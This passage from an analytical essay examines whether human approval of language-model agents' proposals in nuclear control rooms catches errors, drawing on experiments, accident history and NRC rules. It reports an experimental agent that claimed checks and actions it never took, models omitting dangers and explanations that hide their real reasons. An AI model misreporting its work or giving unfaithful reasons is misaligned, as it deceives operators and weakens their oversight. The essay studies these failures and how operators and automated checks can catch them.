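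One objection to the first premise is that approval also slows the machine down and lets the operator refuse because of something the machine has no information about, such as a maintenance worker standing beside the valve. The premise still holds if "look different" covers everything the operator knows, not only the words on the screen, because the proposal looks wrong to an operator who knows about the worker.

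Telling operators to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a framework that helps explain why. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart from their general readiness to say "no". Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, that their descriptions look no different from the others, and that a suspicious operator rejects 30 percent of all proposals. On average, the operator rejects 6 wrong proposals and 294 right ones. Of the 700 they approve, 14 are wrong, the same 2 percent as in the original 1,000.

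Argonne's design is the best objection to the second premise, because a physics model, PRO-AID, makes the diagnosis and GPT-4 only describes it. GPT-4 therefore can't invent a fault to justify an action it has already chosen. But if PRO-AID's diagnosis is wrong, the error can still shape both the action and GPT-4's description, which will probably be as fluent as it would be for a correct diagnosis.

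The third premise is only that an error can shape both the description and the proposed action, and many errors won't. Suppose the Korean planner got the direction of rod movement wrong and wrote that the rods had dropped to 69 steps and should go down to 60. The operator could see the conflict without looking at a gauge. A drifting sensor would be harder to catch, because the planner would receive a false value, describe it accurately and propose a suitable response to it, so the text would be consistent. The premise is therefore stronger for errors about the state of the plant than for errors in choosing a response.

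The fourth premise is false of most control rooms, which are full of instruments, but it can still be true of a particular approval if the operator doesn't check them. The students in Berlin opened most of the readings they needed, whereas Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Even in a fully instrumented control room, the premise can be true at four in the morning if the summary is on the operator's screen and the relevant gauge is three menus away.

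The argument holds in some cases. In the others, the value of approval depends on how often a wrong proposal comes with a description that reveals the error.

### What a clean text is worth

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The text exposes 10 of the wrong ones, perhaps by contradicting itself, and never makes a right proposal look suspicious. The operator rejects those 10 and approves the other 990, which all have clean texts. Of those, 10 are wrong:

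10 ÷ 990 = 1.01 percent.

If none of the errors show in the text, the operator sees 1,000 texts that look correct, 20 of which are wrong. The error rate stays at 2 percent however carefully the operator reads them.

In general, if p is the share of proposals that are wrong and e is the share of those that the text exposes, the share of clean texts that describe wrong proposals is

p(1 − e) ÷ (1 − pe).

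If the text exposes nine errors in ten, the share of approved proposals that are wrong falls to about 0.2 percent. All these figures assume that the operator notices every sign of an error in the text. An operator who notices only 60 percent of the signs in the first example rejects 6 wrong proposals and approves 14, which raises the share to about 1.4 percent.

An operator can catch errors by checking a separate instrument, even when the description reveals none of them. If the instrument reveals 90 percent of errors, the operator rejects 18 of 20 wrong proposals and approves 2, which also leaves about 0.2 percent of approved proposals wrong. The operator's effort is better spent checking the instrument than rereading the description.

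Errors are harder to catch when the descriptions of correct proposals sometimes look suspicious too. If 5 percent of the 980 correct proposals have odd wording, operators will see 49 of these along with the 10 wrong proposals whose text reveals the error. Fewer than one in five suspicious descriptions would then come from a wrong proposal, and an operator could learn to ignore odd wording altogether.

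The 2 percent figure is only an illustration. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents took a simulated reactor through a 66-action shutdown and restart, 100 times for each design. The completion rate was 66.12 percent for a single agent and 78.46 percent for a team of three in which one language model approved or rejected another's plans. These rates are probably averages of how much of the task each run completed, because counting successful runs out of 100 would give whole percentages.

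Many of the team's runs failed because repeated rejections stalled the work, so the share of incomplete runs doesn't measure how often proposals were wrong. Stalling is also safer than carrying out a bad plan if the plant can wait. But the results give no reason to assume that errors will be as rare as 2 percent. The agents used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better.

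### Dangers that the description leaves out

Omission may be the hardest fault for a reader to notice, because every sentence in the text can still be true. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether giving a model a narrow task makes it leave out dangers it would otherwise report. The name of the effect refers to experiments in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

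In a preprint, Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a small growth in the lung, called a nodule, and an unrelated, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. Four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when he asked for all significant findings, but much less often when he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

| Model | Dangerous finding reported when asked about the nodule |
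|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The drop for GPT-4o was 92 percentage points. When told to report only the nodule, all four models left out the other finding every time. Shin also tested the models on 36 driving scenes, where they had to report on the vehicle ahead while another hazard was present. The effect was weaker there, perhaps because the driving hazards stood out more.

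Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by arguing that people in the gorilla experiment also miss the gorilla because of their instructions. It hardly matters to an operator whether a model omits something because of its instructions or because it failed to detect it. The Korean planner's job is to describe one incident and propose a remedy. If a second fault appeared in the data at the same time, a model could describe the first correctly and omit the second.

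The 92-point figure may be too high, because the two language models that judged the answers in the main study read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the radiology test three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the dangerous finding about 20 percent of the time. The drop was therefore closer to 80 points, though the models may also have changed in the meantime. The cases combined eight descriptions of nodules with eight dangerous findings, so they were less varied than 64 separate cases would be.

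The effect also varied between models. In a smaller comparison of three leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nearly all the dangerous findings, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83 and 96 percent of them. Shin also gave the original cases and the narrow reports to a second model and asked it to look for omissions. It found all 24 missing dangers and raised 3 false alerts on 24 cases that had none. The result is promising for the use of a second reader, but both models worked from the same written description, so the second could not have found a danger that a faulty sensor had left out of it.

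No one has shown that the effect is the same size in a reactor control room. Findings from radiology reports and driving scenes reasonably suggest that it could occur there, but they are a poor guide to how often it would.

### Invented checks, doubtful reasons and the wrong command

A language model can also invent things. The early Korean agent asked for approval before each step of a written procedure, then reported what it had done. Lee and colleagues found that it occasionally reported actions it had not taken, including checking variables and changing values. When explicitly told again to do them, it did.

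A description that includes a check the agent never made is particularly harmful because it discourages the operator from making that check. An operator who reads that the agent has confirmed the drain tank's level has less reason to look at the tank. A description of a setting change that never happened misleads operators in much the same way as the relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island did. However, the lamp followed a fixed rule, and no such rule predicts when a model's description will include something that didn't happen.

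Designers try to prevent hallucinations by restricting the model's input and output. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release claiming that the program linking PRO-AID to GPT-4 constrains the model's output to eliminate hallucinations. Such limits should reduce invented sensors and faults, but they don't guarantee that the model will reason correctly from real ones.

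When Argonne's researchers asked GPT-4 about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, for example, it described a rising average and readings that were "becoming less consistent over time", then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. For the faulty TC 117, it cited a rising average and growing scatter as signs of a possible fault. TC 117's readings jumped suddenly, which may justify the different verdicts, but the explanation for TC 119 doesn't make that comparison. Dave and colleagues count the TC 119 answer as correct, and its verdict was correct, but an operator who tried to check that verdict by following the reasons would have had good cause to reject it.

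A model's explanation can also give plausible reasons that aren't the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call such reasons unfaithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

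Current models may reveal more about how they reach their answers, and interpreting plant data differs from answering quiz questions. Still, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the model reached its diagnosis that way. An operator who confirms that the drain tank is filling still can't check whether the model took the tank into account.

Even an accurate and complete description may not match the command. In the Korean agent, the planner writes the steps and a separate worker carries them out. If the text says "reduce power to 90 percent" and the command sets the demand to 80 percent, an operator who approves the text has not approved the actual command. The operator may discover the difference only from the reactor's response.

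Adding approvers doesn't solve this problem when they all rely on the same display. In February 2025, in a case that didn't involve a language model, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page that displayed its details, so the approvers saw an ordinary transfer while authorising something else.

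### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations often don't help people catch a machine's mistakes. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the results of people and AI working together.

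Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), think that explanations in many earlier studies did too little to reduce the work of checking. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of using the explanation and the amount of money at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer sufficiently easier than solving the maze alone.

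A useful explanation makes checking easier or more likely to reveal a mistake, which is consistent with the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. An explanation that merely sounds convincing does neither, and may lead the operator to underestimate the chance that the proposal is wrong.

Language models seem to produce both kinds. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions supports the objection to the sceptic's third premise, since some errors leave signs that readers notice. But errors could be harder to notice in a model that writes more consistently.

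These participants were not operators, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Higher stakes might make people check more. Yamani and colleagues cite one study in which greater risk made participants more accurate but slower, because they spent longer verifying the automation's answers. They also cite work in which high risk made people rely on automation more than on human teammates. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger in a control room, where dangerous situations often also leave little time.

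An operator can check a model's description against an instrument, as a reader checks a claim against its source, but the description has to name an instrument that could expose a mistake. A model that reports a leak at the demineraliser would have to cite the drain tank's level, because checking the collecting tank's level would be quick but almost worthless.

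## Ways to make approval depend on the state of the plant

An approval depends on the state of the plant only if the operator would have answered differently had the plant been in a different state. An operator who reads only a language model's description often has no reason to answer differently. Designers can make it easier to check the plant conditions that should decide the answer, or make that check harder to skip, and they can limit the damage when the operator skips it anyway.

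### Readings that could refute the proposal

The most direct remedy is to display, beside the proposal, the few raw parameters that would show if it is wrong. For the drain valve, these are the drain tank's level and a second measurement of the collecting tank. The operator no longer has to work out which gauge matters or find it, so checking takes less effort and is more likely to expose a mistake.

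These readings have to reach the screen by a path that the language model can't write to. The early Korean agent sometimes reported checks it had never made, and a model that does this could also make up the results. Engineers should choose the readings, using a table that lists in advance what would contradict each diagnosis. If the model chose them, it might pick one that can't show whether the diagnosis is wrong, such as the collecting tank's level. Writing the table takes most of the effort, and it won't cover faults that nobody foresaw.

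More information doesn't help by itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people received AI advice in varying detail, with or without an explanation in words. The richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. However, the added detail concerned the AI's own advice. A drain tank that isn't filling should be more useful, because it is evidence from outside the system that made the diagnosis.

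The wording of the proposal also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices were unbiased. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead, their choices remained unbiased. Similarly, in the icing experiment, wrong information did more harm as a command than as a status display. A plant designer could therefore show the diagnosis and readings first, and the recommended command only after the operator has responded to them.

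An operator can look at a well-chosen reading and still not take it in. More than half of the students in Berlin who followed wrong advice had opened everything they needed to refute it, so there is a case for making the operator do something with the reading rather than just view it.

### Committing to an answer first

One way to do that is to ask for the operator's own diagnosis before showing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI got the ingredient right three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of the three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance by making people choose an ingredient before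 seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | no suggestion | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds.

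Across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the forcing designs made almost no difference, with 57 percent of answers correct compared with 56 percent without them. If they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt slightly when it was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67 percent of answers were correct with forcing and 72 percent without. At those rates, if 2 percent of a machine's proposals are wrong, forcing is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong proposal is at least 13 times as bad as failing to use a right one. That is often the case in a reactor, though not for every proposal the crew sees.

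Professionals show the same trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded their own assessment first and could then revise it. Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of the ones that differed from the AI's. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, they were right slightly more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 percent compared with 62) and slightly less often when it was right (94 compared with 96). The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so ignoring it meant losing some accuracy. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording an assessment first took no extra time.

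In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway towards the AI's advice even after making their own estimates, whether or not the change improved their answer. They seemed to move further under time pressure. Splitting the difference is reasonable for a percentage if both estimates are about equally good, but an operator deciding whether to open a bypass can't average two diagnoses.

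In sleep medicine, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that AI improved the clinical counts about four times as much when it served as a final quality check after the person's own scoring as when it was there from the start. Participants still preferred to have it from the start. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A plant that requires operators to make their own assessment first should expect pressure to remove that step.

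Other results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied written plans that a person reviews before accepting the result, a task closer to reviewing an agent's proposal. They had 214 people review five AI plans for writing tasks, and three of the plans contained an error. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

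According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. They did significantly better than the what-if questions, but no version did significantly better than asking no questions. In a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group comes last instead of first. People also come out as more accurate on the flawed plans, although the raw scores show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the codes for right and wrong answers had been swapped, in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions questions over none. As published, the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

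*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence before seeing a language model's output. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or just entrenches a wrong first answer. In a control room, it may be better to ask operators for an expected reading than for a full diagnosis. An operator who has entered "the drain tank level should be rising if water is leaking there" has less to defend than one who has declared a leak. The entry also identifies which gauge to check.

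### Training in which the aid fails

Letting operators see a machine fail may be more effective than telling them it can. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 participants in a version of the simulated life-support plant. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but neither group checked everything it should have. The experiment was too small to establish how far the extra checking would prevent commission errors. In the later experiment with 88 students, an early failure was followed by fewer errors, which also suggests that experiencing failures helps.

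This training is fairly cheap for a plant that already has a simulator. It can go wrong if operators become so suspicious that they reject good advice, or if they learn to look only for the kind of failure they were shown. For example, practice with wrong diagnoses may do little to prevent omission errors, because in those cases there is no diagnosis to doubt. With a language model, trainers should include wrong proposals that are well written and internally consistent, so that operators learn from experience that good prose is weak evidence that a proposal is correct.

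### Planted errors

Training doesn't show how well people check on an ordinary day. Airports measure this in baggage screening with software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was artificial. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar exercises for people who use AI advice, with healthcare as its example. It defines over-reliance as trusting the AI when the person would have decided better alone. By that definition, missing an inserted error doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because the operator might have missed the same fault unaided. A plant would also need comparison cases in which operators work without the machine.

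Planted errors also give people a reason to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals with 20 errors, an operator found one error for every 56 checks. Adding 20 planted errors would reduce this to about 28. The results could also be used to give operators individual feedback, which seemed to counteract loafing in pairs.

One operator's score would be imprecise, however. An operator who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Pooling 200 planted errors across a crew would narrow the range to roughly 53 to 67 percent. A plant could use the pooled figure to judge its approval screen, but disciplining someone over a single score would be unfair.

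Planting errors is harder in a reactor control room than in baggage screening. A planted proposal must be unable to move any equipment, and even then it distracts operators from a real plant. If planted errors outnumber real ones, an operator who sees a contradictory reading may assume it is a drill, reject the proposal and never investigate the sensor that had drifted. Planting errors in simulator sessions is safer, but operators expect trouble there and probably check more than they would on a quiet night. Mixing a few errors into many hours of correct proposals would reduce that problem but require much more simulator time.

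### Limits behind the operator

Any approver will miss some errors, so designers can add automatic checks between the approval and the equipment. In the later Korean design by Kim and colleagues, each step of an approved plan must pass two gates before the agent carries it out.

The feasibility gate uses current plant data to check whether the step can be carried out. For instance, it blocks a step that needs a valve that has failed or lost communication. It also checks that the agent's software is ready. The safety gate then applies fixed rules, such as limits on core temperature and control rod withdrawal. After that, a language model assesses whether the whole sequence of actions might be dangerous in ways the rules don't cover.

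If a step fails, a planner replaces it or adds steps before it, and the revised plan must be approved and pass through both gates again. The screen shows what changed and why. This process is useful because the plant can change between the operator's approval and the action. It also requires more approvals, and an operator who has already approved the plan may give the revision less attention.

The evidence is three constructed valve-control scenarios. In the first, everything worked and the steps went ahead. In the second, the researchers made the equipment inoperable and the system switched to an alternative. In the third, the equipment worked but the plant was unstable, so the system added steps to stabilise it first. These scenarios show that the parts connect as intended, but they don't measure how often the gates would miss a dangerous step or block a good one.

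Using a language model in the safety gate also makes the gate only partly independent of the planner, because two models reading the same false sensor value could both accept it. This is tolerable if the model can only add refusals to those made by the rules. At worst, it would then miss something the rules would have missed anyway, or delay a good action. If it could overrule a refusal, it could allow actions outside the fixed limits.

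Neither gate is designed to catch a wrong diagnosis. If the collecting tank's sensor has drifted and the demineraliser is healthy, a proposal to bypass the demineraliser could still pass both gates, because the bypass valve works and using it probably breaks no safety rule. Automatic limits are good at stopping actions that are dangerous whatever the cause of the problem, but they can't detect that an action is wrong for the actual fault.

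### Records that show more than a button press

After an incident, a list of approvals shows little about how anyone reached them. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) built a fuller log for a language-model agent in a nuclear simulator. The agent chose from 25 permitted types of action. For each attempted action, the log recorded the time, the procedure step, the action, whether the software accepted it, the reason for any rejection, and the state of the plant beforehand. If the action went ahead, the log also recorded the state afterwards.

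In the published demonstration, the software accepted two of six attempted actions, and the researchers intended it to reject the other four. One rejected action would have set a valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error any such check should catch. Another would have shut down the reactor, and the software blocked it because it wasn't part of the current procedure step. Blocking a shutdown may be reasonable for an experimental agent if people and automatic systems can still shut the reactor down. But the same restriction on an operator would violate the principle that anyone with a licence may put the plant in a safe state.

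Park and colleagues log the model's stated reasons but don't treat them as a truthful account of how it chose. They rely on the plant data from before and after each action. A control room could also log which readings were on the approver's screen, what the approver entered and how long they took. Investigators could then find approvals given despite a contradictory reading, including those that did no harm. As the Berlin experiments showed, such a log wouldn't prove that the person understood the reading.

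Testing needs to involve people as well as software. In their work on a document-search model, Boring and colleagues found that a system could do well on automated measures and still have shortcomings in how people used and trusted it. Their framework includes workflow tests with users before deployment and periodic audits afterwards. For an approval screen, the obvious measure in both is how many wrong proposals the operators stop.

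### Actions that shouldn't wait for consent

Requiring an operator's approval isn't always an improvement. Suppose a reactor's protection system detects a condition that calls for an emergency shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown does 1 unit of harm, while delaying a necessary one by 30 seconds to get approval does 1,000. Even if nine signals in ten were false and the operator recognised every false one, requiring approval would prevent an average of 0.9 units of harm per signal and cause 100. The shutdown should therefore happen automatically, without waiting for the operators, though they can still start one themselves.

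This argument depends on the false action being fairly harmless. A reactor shutdown loses electricity and makes demands on the cooling systems, but the plant is built for it. By contrast, in each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which together killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. An action that bypasses consent should depend on several independent sensors and on a rule simple enough to test thoroughly, which makes a language model a poor source for it.

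Collision-avoidance commands are slightly different because a pilot usually carries them out by hand. The pilot could refuse, but isn't supposed to act as an approver. The equipment on the two aircraft coordinates so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. A crew that stops to consult the controller loses seconds, and a crew that does the opposite of its command can undo the other crew's correct response.

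### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to the 2004 report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, he was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him.

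The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the collision-avoidance system commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see either command on his display, repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own command, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

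If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The Tupolev's crew showed the opposite of automation bias by following a person instead of the machine's correct advice. It would be unfair to call this simple disobedience, because they had conflicting instructions and no time to find out which was right. The BFU also found that the international and national rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the plane's operations manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions.

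The pilots needed to know beforehand which instruction took priority, and a longer check would not have helped them. The BFU recommended a rule requiring pilots to follow the collision-avoidance command even when a controller says otherwise. Obeying a false command usually means a few hundred feet of unnecessary climb or descent. That can cause trouble in crowded airspace, but it is much less dangerous than hesitating over a true one.

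### The leak proposal as an approval screen

The leaking drain valve leaves the crew 80 minutes, so a confirmation gate makes sense and the question is what to put on it.

Apart from the approve and reject buttons, the simplest screen shows only the model's text, which identifies the drain valve as the cause and recommends the bypass. A careful reader could catch a contradiction or a wrong valve name in the text, but could not tell from it that a level sensor had drifted.

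A better screen adds three items that the model can't edit:

- **Drain tank level:** 22 percent now, 22 percent ten minutes ago. Expected now if the valve is leaking: 32 percent.
- **Collecting tank, second sensor:** steady at 41 percent.
- **Commands waiting to be sent:** open bypass valve, shut feed valve.

The expected rise is 10 percent because ten minutes of leakage at 5 gallons a minute would add 50 gallons to a 500-gallon drain tank. Here the tank's level hasn't risen at all, and the second sensor shows no loss of water, so the operator should suspect the first sensor. If the second sensor's reading were falling too, water would probably be escaping somewhere else. The list of commands comes from the control system, so the operator can compare what will happen with the model's description.

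In the most demanding version, the operator must enter the drain tank's current level and its level ten minutes ago before the screen displays the proposal. The operator reads both from a chart recorder on the panel, which has its own sensor and wiring. The screen hides its own readings until the operator has entered both, so the operator can't copy them. If the entries don't fit the diagnosis, the "approve" button stays disabled until the supervisor records a reason for going ahead. This override is necessary because a leak that began two minutes ago would have raised the tank's level by only 2 percentage points, which is easy to miss on a chart.

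The times in the table are rough estimates for a practised operator.

| Error | Text alone | With readings | With readings and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contradicts itself | Yes, if read closely | Yes, if read closely | Yes, if read closely |
| Level sensor has drifted, no leak | No | Yes, if the operator takes in the readings | Yes, the entry doesn't fit |
| Water is leaking somewhere else | No | Yes, if the operator takes in the readings | Yes, the entry doesn't fit |
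| Command differs from the text | No | Yes, if the operator compares them | Yes, if the operator compares them |
| Drain tank's displayed level is stuck | No | No, a real leak looks false | Yes, the chart disagrees |
| Text omits an unrelated second fault | No | No | No |
| Time to approve | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The earlier arithmetic for clean texts favours the screens with an independent reading, but no one has tested these designs, and a tired operator could still type a number without thinking. If the entry is required, the approval at least cannot go through when the drain tank is steady, unless someone decides to override the block.

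The required entry takes two minutes, which uses up 10 gallons of a 400-gallon margin, an acceptable loss for one leak. For a team supervising six reactors with a proposal every five minutes, it would be a heavy burden, because the entries alone would take up 40 percent of one operator's time. The crew can undo a demineraliser bypass fairly easily, so the screen with readings is probably enough for it. The required entry is better kept for actions that are hard to reverse and can wait two minutes.

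## What nuclear, aviation and AI rules require of the person who approves

Whether a plant has to build any of these screens depends on what the law requires of the approver. A rule can require someone to be in the room, to agree to an action, to be competent to judge it, or to verify that it is right. An inspector can confirm presence, consent and competence fairly easily from records, but verification is much harder to confirm, and most of the rules don't require it.

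### Who may move a reactor's control rods

Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), a licence condition for operating US reactors, the company that runs a plant may let only a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with limited exceptions (eCFR). "Controls" covers only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away (FindLaw). Control rods qualify, but a demineraliser bypass valve probably doesn't.

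Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, such as a turbine's steam valves. Drawing more steam cools the water returning to the reactor, which in most designs raises its power. People without a licence may operate such equipment, but "only with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. This rule suits a worker who telephones the control room before turning a valve, because the operator can ask what the worker is doing and why, and can refuse.

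When software proposes the action, pressing "approve" is clearly consent. Whether the operator also has the required knowledge is harder to settle, because the paragraph doesn't specify what they must know. On a narrow reading, they need to know only which equipment is about to move and how. On a broader one, they must also know enough about the plant to judge whether it should move. An operator who has read only an accurate description of the command satisfies the narrow reading. If the command differs from the description, the operator didn't know what they were approving on either reading.

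Paragraph (i) also fits software badly, because it restricts what people may do, and automatic controllers have moved control rods for decades without a licence. A company could argue that an operator who approves an agent's proposal is manipulating the controls through the software. That argument is easy to accept when one button press causes one known movement, but less convincing when it starts a sequence that the agent can revise as it goes.

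### Presence and competence

A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. The regulation requires a senior operator in the control room in addition to the person at the controls of each fuelled reactor. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Two running reactors need two senior operators and three operators if they share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate ones.

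These staffing numbers ensure that somebody is available to check a proposal, but not that the person checks it. A head count would not have distinguished the sleeping crew at Peach Bottom from an attentive one. Limits on working hours address only part of that problem.

Still, the staffing rule would prevent a small team from having to handle too many proposals for several reactors at once. Under 50.54, each fuelled reactor needs its own licensed person at the controls, who would deal only with that reactor's proposals. A company that wanted a smaller team would need an exemption or different rules.

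The regulations also set fairly demanding standards of competence. eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* limits an operator's licence to a named facility and specified controls, and restricts how someone who hasn't been actively doing the job can return to it. Plants must run requalification programmes. A current licence is good evidence that an operator could have found and understood the relevant reading, but not that they looked at it on a particular night.

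Two of the conditions come closer to requiring judgement or attention. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence if the departure is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve the departure first, and has that standard to apply. It is hard to see how anyone could apply it properly using only a summary written by the system that proposed the departure.

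The other condition applies when a crew loads or moves fuel in the reactor. A senior operator must directly supervise the work, and the company may not give that person other duties at the same time. A regulator could write a similar rule for approving high-risk proposals. It would take a lot of staff time, but approvers would no longer have other duties to attend to, which is a common reason for not checking.

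### New reactors under Part 53

Companies building new reactors can now choose another framework, Part 53. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC wants it to make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper while giving priority to safety.

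eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides Part 53 plants into two classes. Roughly speaking, "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants need people to act to limit an accident, and "self-reliant-mitigation" plants don't. The self-reliant plants use "generally licensed reactor operators", whose training and examination programmes need the commission's approval.

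In both classes, only licensed people may manipulate the controls. For other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* drops the phrase "knowledge and consent" and instead allows someone to operate the equipment only while a licensed person is monitoring plant conditions.

This is weaker in that nobody with a licence has to agree to the action. But it is arguably stricter about evidence, because monitoring means looking at something, while an operator can consent without looking at the plant. A company might claim that reading a language model's summary counts as monitoring. I doubt it does if the summary describes a single moment and the operator never looks at a live reading. Even on a strict interpretation, the person monitoring doesn't have to test the diagnosis behind the action.

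Part 53 drops the monitoring requirement during load following, when a plant adjusts its output to match demand on the grid. Load following is allowed if a licensed operator, an automated control system or a suitably conservative automatic protection system can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant. A machine may therefore refuse demands on its own. This is defensible because a human approver is likely to add least when demands arrive often and the limits are easy to define in advance, as they are here.

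The design requirements do more to help operators verify a proposed action than the rules about people do. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a plant to measure, record and display its key parameters, and to show trends on demand. The plant must also show operators directly whether important relief and safety valves are open or closed, which the lamp at Three Mile Island did not do. A control room that showed only generated text would almost certainly break these rules. A control room that had all the required displays, but on different screens from the approval button, might comply.

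Part 53 also replaces the fixed staffing table with a plan that the commission must approve. At plants that depend on operators' actions, human factors analyses must support the proposed staffing levels. Applicants must also state which safety functions they assign to people, automation and the physics of the design. If an applicant assigns a person to approve a machine's proposals, the commission could ask for evidence that people can do this at the expected rate. It could also accept a smaller crew than the old table allows, so the effect on approvals will depend on how demanding the reviewers are.

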